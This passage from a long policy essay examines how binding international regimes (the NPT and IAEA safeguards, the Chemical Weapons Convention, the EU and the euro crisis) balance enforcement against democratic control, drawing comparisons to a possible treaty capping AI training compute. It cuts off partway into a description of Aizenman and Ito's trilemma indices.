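Governments settled for something closer to the Soviet offer of 1947. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, four years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology. Countries keep their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency checks that nobody diverts material from them to weapons. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has required every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards.

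Safeguards work much like an audit. A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and how each plant is designed. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and they leave cameras and tamper-proof seals behind. For each plant they calculate the material unaccounted for:

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

Here *B* is what the plant held at the start of the period, *R* is what it received or produced, *S* is what it shipped out, and *E* is what inspectors find at the end. If nobody has taken anything, *M* should be zero, but no measurement is exact. A large plant can extract 8,000 kilograms of plutonium from used fuel each year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. This is why the agency also relies on cameras and seals, and why Oppenheimer's group had not wanted governments to own such plants.

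Audits of declared nuclear material also miss whatever a government does not declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places the government has not declared as nuclear sites. By mid-2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the protocol in force.

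The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return get help with civilian nuclear power. The five nuclear-weapon states accept only the safeguards they volunteer for, usually on some civilian plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

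Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. The nearest exception was the bilateral New START treaty, under which American and Russian teams inspected each other's missile bases until 2020. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The unequal terms have become harder to change over time. Any amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five weapon states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's board, so any of the five can block one. The other members originally had some leverage because the treaty was due to last 25 years, after which a majority could choose to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote, in return for commitments on disarmament and stronger review conferences every five years, so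 the weapon states no longer needed the others to agree to a renewal.

The record since then suggests that this mattered. At the review conference of spring 2026, an early draft of the final document included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, but this was among the passages that negotiators removed or weakened, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball, reporting from New York in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), say that the five weapon states agreed on little else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The conference still failed to adopt the document, mainly because of a sentence about Iran. It was the third failure in a row, and the next conference is not until 2031.

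Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally easy. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the member itself judges whether they have. North Korea joined in 1985. After inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts and asked to see two more sites, it announced in March 1993 that it was leaving, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only one day's notice remained. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

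The NPT does not require a departing member to give up what it built as a member, and North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left. The MIRI draft on AI would make a state get rid of its chips before leaving, which looks like a response to this problem. The NPT's members have never formally agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the UN's usual total of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

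Iran is now the regime's hardest case. In June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The board could have reported Iran to the Security Council, where any of the five weapon states can veto a response, but it held off to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that a government cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

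The agency reported the consequences in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Before the bombing, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and it had verified all but eight kilograms. By the agency's measure, this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. A year later, the agency could not say where the uranium was or how much remained. Iran had not let its inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and in the months the report covered they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran argued that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

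The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By November, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still did not know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working at the time (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026), but it also led to inspectors losing their access. Using air strikes to enforce an AI treaty would probably involve a similar trade-off between destroying known facilities and being able to inspect them.

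Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In late November, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would pass such a law quickly once Iran's leadership decided, the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026) reported. So the leadership will make the choice, rather than the elected parliament.

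The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than its review conferences suggest. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and pressure from the superpowers also discouraged governments from building one. South Africa gave up a small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. Even during the war in Ukraine, the International Atomic Energy Agency was able to draw its usual safeguards conclusion for the country in 2025, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

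South Korea comes closest to a test of Rodrik's conflict, because its voters seem to disagree with the NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in 2022, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, and later polls have found similar majorities. Every government has nevertheless stayed in the NPT, including conservative ones that openly discussed acquiring the weapons. Support falls when pollsters mention sanctions or the departure of American troops, so voters may want the weapons only if they can avoid such consequences. They can still legally elect a government that would leave the treaty, but the consequences of leaving are serious enough that no major party has won a campaign centred on withdrawal.

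### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires all 193 members to give up chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which held by far the largest stocks. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the weapons that members had declared. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Chemical weapons fit that pattern, because armies with nuclear weapons and accurate bombs had little need for nerve gas.

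The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out routine inspections of declared military sites and chemical factories. Factories have to report certain chemicals above set amounts. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses, such as making pesticides or ink, so inspectors check that a factory makes what its owner declared.

Challenge inspections deal with sites that a government has not declared. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors land. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within twelve hours. The government must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours.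 Under an arrangement called managed access, it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms they see, but it must then show in some other way that it is hiding nothing illegal.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. A government that accused another and found nothing would look foolish, and it might face a request to inspect its own sites in return. The possibility of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to tell. Members have often suspected cheating, most obviously by Syria, which joined in 2013 and whose air force went on using chemical weapons, according to OPCW investigators. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the harshest penalty they have imposed on any country.

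Amending the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention takes a special conference, where a single vote against can block the change. The lists of controlled chemicals are easier to change. A member proposes an addition, the Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, all the members decide together. After Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, members used this procedure to add that family of chemicals to the lists, with Russia's agreement. A treaty that capped training compute could allow its threshold to be changed in the same way, with technical staff advising and governments making the decision.

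The staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are less insulated from political pressure than they look. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members to dismiss the organisation's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, partway through his second term, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have complicated the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

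#### Limits set by Congress and the courts

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions, although the treaty forbids reservations. The 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The OPCW uses certified laboratories in many countries so that nobody has to trust one government's chemists, and the American rule defeats that purpose. If a company refuses entry, inspectors need a warrant, which for a challenge inspection requires probable cause.

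The warrant rule protects a constitutional right and would probably cause little delay. The presidential veto is a much bigger exception, because it lets the most powerful member opt out of the treaty's strictest obligation whenever it chooses. Congress was doing the job of a democratic legislature when it decided the terms on which its country would be bound. But other governments had no vote on those terms, and they can now cite them if they want to turn inspectors away.

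Local voters also changed how the United States carried out the treaty. People living near the weapons depots at Richmond, Kentucky, and Pueblo, Colorado, opposed plans to burn the weapons because they feared the emissions. In the 1990s Congress stopped the incinerators there and paid for other methods, which took much longer. The United States missed its final deadline of 2012 by eleven years. The other members could have treated this as a serious breach, but they voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to let late possessors finish under closer reporting. This is one of the better examples of a binding regime coexisting with local democracy, though it depended on members believing that the United States intended to finish. Tolerating a late start to a ban on AI training would be riskier, since the delay could give a country enough time to build the system.

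The case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, gave the Supreme Court a chance to consider how far a treaty can reach into the affairs of a federation's states. After learning that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, Bond spread an arsenic compound stolen from her employer and another chemical bought online on the friend's door handle, car and mailbox at least two dozen times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law, which makes it a crime to use a toxic chemical as a weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

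Bond argued that the Constitution leaves ordinary assaults to the states, and that a treaty could not give Congress power over them. The main precedent against her was *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a treaty protecting migratory birds, in which the Court ruled that Congress may pass whatever laws are needed to carry out a valid treaty, even on matters it could not otherwise regulate.

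All nine justices sided with Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to make a local poisoning a federal crime, and that nobody would ordinarily call what Bond did chemical warfare. He did not decide the constitutional question. Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to her.

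The decision left the treaty intact, and the federal government can still prosecute a terrorist who makes sarin. It also left *Missouri v. Holland* standing, though three justices wanted to limit the treaty power. This probably matters less than it seems for a cap on AI training, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips bought across state lines, and Congress could regulate it under its power over interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. The decision would matter more for a treaty that controlled what individuals do with AI at home.

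### Dahl's guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that voters had lost control of nuclear weapons without any international authority taking it from them. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he compared American nuclear policy to guardianship, Plato's idea that the people who know best should rule. Small groups of officials and specialists had made most of the important choices about how many weapons to build, what to aim them at and when to use them, without public debate and often in secret.

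The history supports his view. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president. In Britain, a few ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without telling the rest of the cabinet. Parliament heard about it sixteen months later, in a brief answer to a planted question. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that his predecessors had spent nearly £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing.

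Dahl took the argument for guardians seriously, since nuclear strategy is complicated and most citizens know little about it. But he argued that to deserve unchecked power, guardians would need to know which ends are right as well as how to achieve them, and be trustworthy enough to pursue those ends. Physicists and generals have no special training in choosing ends. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of leading to a war that kills 100 million people, and another is certain to lead to smaller wars that kill one million. The expected number of deaths is the same. Experts can help to estimate these figures, but whether to accept a small risk of catastrophe is a moral judgement that they are no better qualified to make than other citizens.

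He also doubted the experts' technical knowledge. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so theories about how leaders would behave in one rest on very little evidence. This part of his argument applies fairly well to predictions about superintelligent AI, on which specialists disagree enormously.

One reply is that this is ordinary delegation. Voters choose a president, the president appoints the specialists, and if people dislike the results they can elect somebody else. Dahl accepted that democracies have to delegate, but he argued that voters could no longer meaningfully take the power back because they did not know what the specialists had decided. New Zealand shows that voters sometimes can. Its Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. The new government turned away an American warship that might have been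 carrying them, and it kept the policy when the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. Secrecy was less of an obstacle there because everyone could understand the question of whether to let a ship into port.

The need for speed is a better argument for leaving nuclear decisions to guardians. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have ten minutes to respond, and no legislature can meet in that time. But this justifies giving guardians only the decision to launch. Legislatures have years to consider how many missiles to buy and whether to promise never to use them first.

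One reply is that the public may be less careful than the experts. In a 2015 online survey, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers. A majority said they would approve of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians, if that would end the war instead. Answers to a hypothetical survey question are a poor guide to what people would want after a real debate, however. Dahl's remedy was to give citizens better information and more chances to deliberate. In 1989 he suggested assemblies of about a thousand people, chosen by lot, who would study a single issue for perhaps a year. Governments have since tried smaller versions on subjects such as abortion and climate policy, but not on nuclear weapons.

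If Dahl was right, voters may have little control over a secret and technical subject to begin with, so it is misleading to compare a binding regime with full democratic control. A treaty could even give them some control back. The IAEA's report on Iran of 4 June 2026 was for official use only, but the board released it six days later, with estimates of Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. By contrast, Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational nuclear stockpile in 2021. International inspectors have no right to count it, and British voters cannot find out the number. Dahl would probably not have put much weight on this, since he later doubted that international organisations could be democratic at all.

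## European integration and the euro crisis, 1992 to 2020

The European Union is a good place to examine Dahl's doubt because its members joined as democracies and have pooled more sovereignty than any other group of states. EU institutions can overrule a government on matters from chemical safety to interest rates, while nuclear inspectors can only report one. In 1992 twelve countries signed the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the Union on top of an older trading community and set a timetable for a single currency. By 2013 the Union had 28 members.

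### How the pooling works

The EU's strongest legal power, the supremacy of its law over national law, comes from a court ruling rather than its founding treaties. In 1964 the European Court of Justice heard the case of Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who had refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire because he objected to Italy nationalising the industry. The court ruled that a member state cannot use a national law, even a later one, to override European law. Supremacy works because ordinary national judges apply it. A judge in Munich who finds that a German statute conflicts with a European rule has to set the statute aside, so a government that wants to ignore the rule has to defy its own courts. The Union therefore needs few officials. According to *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik 2002), it employed about one-fortieth as many people as the comparable US federal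 civilian workforce.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Most then need the approval of the European Parliament, which voters have elected directly since 1979, and of the Council, where national ministers sit. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's people. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population between them, but they cannot block a law without a fourth country. Any single government can be outvoted, although tax and foreign policy still mostly require unanimity. Every member must agree to and ratify changes to the treaties.

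The European Central Bank (ECB) sets one interest rate for every country that uses the euro. It may not take instructions from governments or lend to them directly. A national parliament can usually change its own central bank's law by an ordinary vote, but changing the ECB's most important rules requires amending a treaty. Moravcsik, who defends the EU against most of its critics, conceded that the ECB is more independent of political pressure than any known national central bank.

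The EU can outvote a member government more easily than it can make that government comply. In September 2015, as large numbers of refugees reached Europe, interior ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the scheme and were outvoted. Hungary's government then held a referendum in which 98% of valid votes supported its position, but too few people cast valid votes for the result to count. Hungary took nobody under the scheme. In April 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law, but the scheme had expired in 2017. A limit on AI training could not work if a ruling against a country that ignored it took more than four years.

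### Voters who said no

Denmark's constitution lets parliament transfer powers to an international body by a five-sixths majority, and otherwise requires a referendum. Only two parties opposed the Maastricht Treaty, but they had enough seats to force a referendum, and on 2 June 1992 50.7% of voters rejected the treaty, a margin of about 47,000 votes. Since the treaty needed ratification by all twelve member states, Denmark could have stopped it for everyone, as Rhode Island had stopped the American import duty.

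Denmark's pro-treaty politicians first had to guess what voters had meant by rejecting the Maastricht Treaty. According to *From Maastricht to Edinburgh* (Krunke, 2005), they negotiated with the Socialist People's Party, the largest party that had campaigned against it, and seven of the eight parties in parliament agreed on four exceptions. Denmark would stay out of the single currency, the common defence policy, EU citizenship and any transfer of sovereignty over justice and police. The other governments accepted these exceptions in Edinburgh in December 1992 without changing the treaty. Danish voters approved it in May 1993, with 56.7% in favour on a turnout of 86.5%.

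Some foreign newspapers and academics called this a trick to make the Danes vote twice on the same text. Krunke partly disagrees, because the exceptions closely matched what the Socialist People's Party had campaigned against. Later referendums also suggest that the exceptions were real. Danish voters refused to join the euro in 2000, kept the justice exception in 2015, and gave up the defence exception in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Denmark may give up an exception whenever it likes, but it would need every other government's agreement to get a new one.

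Denmark stayed out of the euro but has little freedom to set its own interest rates. Its central bank keeps the krone close to a fixed rate against the euro, and money moves freely, so under the monetary trilemma its interest rate has to follow the ECB's. When investors bet against the fixed rate in early 2015, the bank cut its deposit rate to −0.75%. Denmark could legally drop the fixed rate at any time, but while it keeps it, it has to follow ECB decisions on which it has no vote.

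In 2004 the member governments signed a constitution for the European Union, which could not take effect until all 25 members had ratified it (Miller 2005, House of Commons Library). In February 2005, 77% of Spanish voters approved it. On 29 May, 54.7% of French voters rejected it on a turnout of 69.3%, according to the European Commission's *The European Constitution* (2005). Three days later 61.5% of Dutch voters also rejected it, according to IFES, which tracks elections. The Dutch vote was only advisory, but the government had promised to respect it if, among other things, turnout reached 30%, as Deloy and Levy reported in *The dutch reject the european constitution* (2005). Turnout was over 60%.

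Reynié, in *29 mai 2005, un paysage dynamité*, reads the French result mainly as a protest against the national government. In one survey, 52% of no voters gave the economic and social situation in France as a reason. This is a good reason not to treat a referendum as a considered verdict on a treaty, but every election has the same problem, and election results still stand.

Governments dropped the word "constitution" and put most of the contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007. The French and Dutch parliaments ratified it without a referendum. French voters had elected Nicolas Sarkozy president after he said during the campaign that he would ratify it through parliament, so they were not simply ignored, but they did not get another vote on the text itself. Ireland was the only member to hold a referendum. In 2008, 53.4% of voters there rejected the treaty. In 2009, 67.1% approved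 it, after the other governments had given guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and promised that every country would keep its own commissioner.

### Is there a democratic deficit?

Moravcsik defends the EU's democratic legitimacy partly by pointing to the limits on its power. In 2002 its budget was capped at about 1.3% of its members' combined output, and it had no police force or army. A law needed at least 74% of the weighted votes in the Council, more than almost any country then required to amend its constitution. Voters could influence EU laws through the Parliament and, more importantly, through their own ministers, whom national governments could instruct or recall at any time.

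He accepts that judges, central bankers and competition officials in the EU are insulated from voters, but points out that the same is true in most democracies. He argues that this is because few citizens want to study product standards, minorities need protection from majorities, and a well-organised industry can often persuade politicians to protect it at the expense of millions of consumers who each lose a little. He does not expect more participation to help, because the five issues that mattered most to western European voters were health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation, and none of them was primarily the EU's responsibility.

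Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, grant much of this, including that EU policies may end up fairly close to what the average voter wants. They object that nobody competes for control of the EU in an election that voters could use to replace its leaders. People form their views of a policy partly by hearing rival parties argue about it, so technocrats cannot look up what voters want and deliver it. An issue may also seem too dull to vote on only because no party has an incentive to fight over it. And if voters have no alternative EU leaders to support, those who dislike a policy have little choice but to oppose the Union itself. This last point has held up well, since parties hostile to the EU or the euro gained ground in many countries over the following decade.

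They also use Moravcsik's point about lobbies against him. A system with many veto points lets a small group block something that most people want, as the gun lobby has done in the United States, and it makes existing laws hard to repeal. Once a law has passed with a large majority, it stays until the Commission proposes a change and a similar majority supports it, even if the law has lost half its support. Rodrik's conflict arises here from procedure, and it would arise under any treaty where changing a rule takes as much agreement as making it.

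Later events gave each side some support. Before the 2014 election the European parties named candidates for president of the Commission, and the Parliament pressed governments to appoint Jean-Claude Juncker, whose group had won the most seats. In 2019 governments nominated Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been one of the parties' candidates. Turnout fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014 but recovered to 51% in 2019, which suggests that voters' interest in the EU can grow.

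Moravcsik had predicted that the arrangement would last, "barring a severe crisis". One began seven years later.

### The euro crisis

Countries that joined the euro gave up the power to devalue. Investors stopped lending to Greece in 2010, after its government admitted that its deficit was far larger than reported. Because it could not devalue, Greece had to become competitive again mainly by cutting wages, as Britain had tried to do under the gold standard. The other euro countries and the IMF lent it money in instalments. In return, Greece signed a memorandum that listed the taxes it would raise, the spending it would cut and the laws it would pass. Officials from the Commission, the ECB and the IMF, known as the troika, checked its progress before each payment. Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus later signed memoranda too. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment passed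 27%.

The memoranda weaken Moravcsik's defence, at least for the countries that needed loans. He had listed pensions, health spending and taxes as matters that stayed national, but foreign officials were now negotiating them in detail.

On 31 October 2011 the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on a second loan agreement. The leaders of Germany and France summoned him to Cannes, told him the real question was whether Greece would stay in the euro, and held back the next instalment of the first loan. He cancelled the referendum and resigned, and Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, replaced him at the head of a coalition.

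In Italy the pressure came mostly from investors. In August 2011 the ECB sent Silvio Berlusconi's government a list of reforms it wanted, including changes to pensions and to the rules on dismissing workers, and a few days later it began buying Italian bonds. In November the interest rate on Italy's ten-year debt passed 7%, Berlusconi lost his majority, and the president appointed Mario Monti, an economist and former EU commissioner. Monti's cabinet contained no elected politicians, but the lower house of parliament approved it by 556 votes to 61, so Italy still followed democratic procedure. In the February 2013 election, Monti's alliance won about 10% of the vote, and the Five Star Movement, which wanted a referendum on the euro, won about a quarter.

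Alonso (2013), in *The Eurozone is not suffering from an economic crisis*, warns against blaming Brussels, arguing that national politicians had more room to shape European decisions than they admitted to their voters. Italy fits her argument fairly well, because the main parties were willing to vote for unpopular measures that someone else would have to sign. Greece fits less well, because a government weeks from running out of money has little bargaining power.

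Voters in the lending countries also lost some control. In October 2011 Slovakia's parliament voted against enlarging the eurozone's rescue fund. The prime minister had made the vote a matter of confidence, so her government fell. Two days later parliament passed the measure in exchange for an early election.

#### The Greek referendum

In January 2015 Greeks elected Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end the cuts and keep the euro. Before the vote, Rodrik wrote in Social Europe's *Greek Elections, Democracy, Political Trilemma, and all that* that Syriza's demand for debt relief was reasonable and that the danger lay in how Germany and others might respond. He described the euro as the first monetary union of democracies that kept their political sovereignty. Its founders had never openly discussed whether the Union would also need a common government.

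Talks failed in June, and the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the lenders' latest offer. The ECB stopped increasing its emergency support for Greek banks, which closed the next day and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. Greece missed a payment to the IMF. On 5 July, with the banks still shut, 61.3% of voters rejected the offer.

Eight days later Tsipras accepted terms that were at least as strict, in return for up to €86 billion in loans. Greece agreed to raise value-added tax, cut pensions and transfer state assets to a fund that would sell or manage them. In the areas the deal covered, it also had to agree draft laws with its lenders before sending them to parliament. Parliament passed the first measures on 15 July with 229 votes out of 300. The government relied on opposition votes because many Syriza members refused to support the measures.

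Greece's 2015 bailout referendum is the clearest case in the EU's history of voters rejecting a policy and getting it anyway, but several facts complicate that reading. The offer on the ballot had expired before the vote. Polls found that around three-quarters of Greeks wanted to keep the euro, and in September, after Tsipras had signed the deal, they re-elected Syriza with almost the same share of the vote. The bailout money also came from taxpayers in other countries, whose parliaments had a democratic claim of their own, and the German parliament approved the talks by 439 votes to 119. Greeks could have refused the terms if they had been willing to leave the euro, but nobody could offer what most of them wanted, which was to keep the euro and set their own budget.

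Matthijs (2017), in *Integration at What Price?*, argues that Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy had to give up both democracy and sovereignty to stay in the euro, while the richer members mostly faced no such choice. This is consistent with Rodrik's trilemma, which limits a country to at most two of the three goals but does not guarantee it two. However, the trilemma leaves out whether a country was lending or borrowing, which made more difference to its voters than the rules all members shared.

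Crum (2013), in *Saving the Euro at the cost of democracy?*, matched Europe's options to Rodrik's triangle. Crum thought Europe was following "executive federalism", in which national leaders settle economic policy together and their parliaments have less say, giving up democracy. Democratic federalisation would move the decisions to elected European institutions and give up the nation-state, and dissolving the euro would give up integration. Crum concluded that executive federalism was defensible because it prevented a break-up and still respected national self-government, but that it weakened democracy and Europe should look for ways to reduce that harm.

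Little has come of that. EU leaders had already promised stronger democratic legitimacy in June 2012, as one of four "building blocks" described in *Should the Economic and Monetary Union be democratic after all?*. By late 2014 they had moved the supervision of large banks to the ECB, which gave an insulated body significant new power. The eurozone still has no parliament of its own. Its permanent rescue fund, set up in 2012, weights votes by the money each country put in. Urgent decisions need 85% of the votes, so Germany, France and Italy can each block them, while Greece has under 3%. Scharpf (2015), in *Democracy large and small*, was more pessimistic than Crum, and thought Europe was trapped between weakened national democracies and a European democracy paralysed by vetoes.

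### The German court's limits

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been the most persistent check on the transfer of powers to the EU. When Germans challenged the Maastricht Treaty, the court reasoned that the right to vote for the German parliament, the Bundestag, would become meaningless if the Bundestag gave away too many powers. According to the *Statement by the Press Office of the Federal Constitutional Court* (1993), the court approved the treaty but held that the Bundestag must retain powers "of substantial importance". It also reserved the right to check whether EU bodies were exceeding the powers that Germany had given them.

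In *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the German Federal Constitutional Court went further. It found a "structural democratic deficit" in the EU that a stronger European Parliament could reduce but not remove, partly because votes for that parliament do not count equally. A German member represents roughly ten times as many people as a Maltese one. The court listed areas in which countries must keep enough room to decide for themselves, including criminal law, the use of force, basic decisions on taxing and spending, social policy and education. Germany, the EU's largest member, could join a European federal state, one of Rodrik's three options, only if its people first adopted a new constitution.

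In May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court acted on its warnings and ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers in buying more than €2 trillion of public debt to push up inflation. According to the court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had not shown that it had weighed this aim against the side effects for savers, tenants and others. The Court of Justice had approved the purchases in 2018, but the German judges called its reasoning incomprehensible and declined to follow it. They told the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB justified the purchases. *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (Böttner, 2021) calls the ruling a shock because the court had never before found that an EU body had exceeded its powers.

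The Court of Justice replied that only it could decide such questions, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. In practice, the ECB gave German officials documents showing its reasoning, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases went on. Germany's constitutional court has never stopped a step in integration. It has mostly obliged German governments to ask parliament first, which is a real gain for democratic control that required giving up little. But it also set an example for other countries. In October 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its allies, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. A national court's veto can therefore also help a government weaken democracy.

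### Britain leaves

The EU's treaties had no general rule on leaving until the Treaty of Lisbon added Article 50. A member that wants to leave notifies the others and then has two years to negotiate a withdrawal agreement, which needs a qualified majority of the remaining governments and the consent of the European Parliament. If there is no agreement when the time runs out, membership ends unless every other government agrees to an extension. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that a country can cancel its notice without anyone's permission.

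On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the EU, on a turnout of 72%. Theresa May's government gave notice in March 2017, which started a two-year deadline that favoured the EU. If talks failed, Britain would lose its trading arrangements with its largest market overnight. The EU insisted on settling Britain's outstanding payments, the rights of citizens living abroad and the Irish border before it would discuss trade, and May accepted. In January 2019 the House of Commons rejected her agreement by 432 votes to 202, then rejected it twice more. The EU extended the deadline three times, and Boris Johnson replaced May as prime minister. He won a large majority in December 2019, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. It followed EU law without a vote on it for eleven more months while the two sides negotiated a trade deal.

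Much of the delay arose because the referendum had not settled what kind of exit voters wanted. Britain still left, as voters had chosen, against the wishes of most members of parliament and every other EU government. It chose the nation-state and mass politics over deep integration, one of the combinations possible in Rodrik's triangle. It regained the formal right to make its own rules, but British companies that sell in the EU must still meet EU rules, including the AI Act, on which Britain had no vote.

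Britain could leave because it had opted out of the euro in 1992 and, unlike Greece, still had its own currency. Its voters also wanted to leave, unlike Greece's. Britain's exit and Denmark's exceptions suggest that a binding regime can survive democratic disagreement if members can opt out of parts of it, or leave if they are willing to accept the consequences. Other members can more easily allow this when leaving mainly harms the country that leaves. Britain's departure did not make it harder for France to maintain the single market, and no other country has left since. A cap on AI training would be different, because one country outside it could defeat its purpose for everyone.

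In Northern Ireland, 55.8% of voters had chosen to remain, and neither the UK nor the EU wanted checks on the land border with Ireland, so the region, unlike the rest of the UK, still follows EU rules on goods. Its voters no longer elect members of the European Parliament, and no minister represents them in the Council. Instead, the withdrawal agreement gives their regional assembly a vote every few years on whether those rules should continue to apply. In December 2024 it voted to keep them, with every unionist member against.

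## Tests and criticisms of the trilemma, 2000 to 2026

People who write about Rodrik's trilemma usually cite dramatic cases, such as the gold standard or Greece in 2015, where the conflict is easy to see. A proper test would also include the many countries where nothing dramatic happened. The first two attempts at such a test came out in 2020, a few months apart, and reached different conclusions about rich countries.

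### Measuring the triangle

Aizenman and Ito (2020), in *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, scored 139 countries on globalisation, democracy and sovereignty from 1975 to 2016. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of several indicators, with weights chosen to capture as much of their shared variation as possible.

The globalisation index covers flows of trade and capital, the legal barriers to both, tourism, migration, telephone calls, embassies, and the number of treaties and international organisations a country has joined. The democracy index combines a standard rating of political institutions with a measure of how hard it is for one leader to change policy alone. The sovereignty index combines how far one party dominates the government, whether nationalists run it, and whether it controls the whole legislature.

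Aizenman and Ito then looked for weights *a*, *b* and *c* that would make

*aG* + *bD* + *cS* = 1

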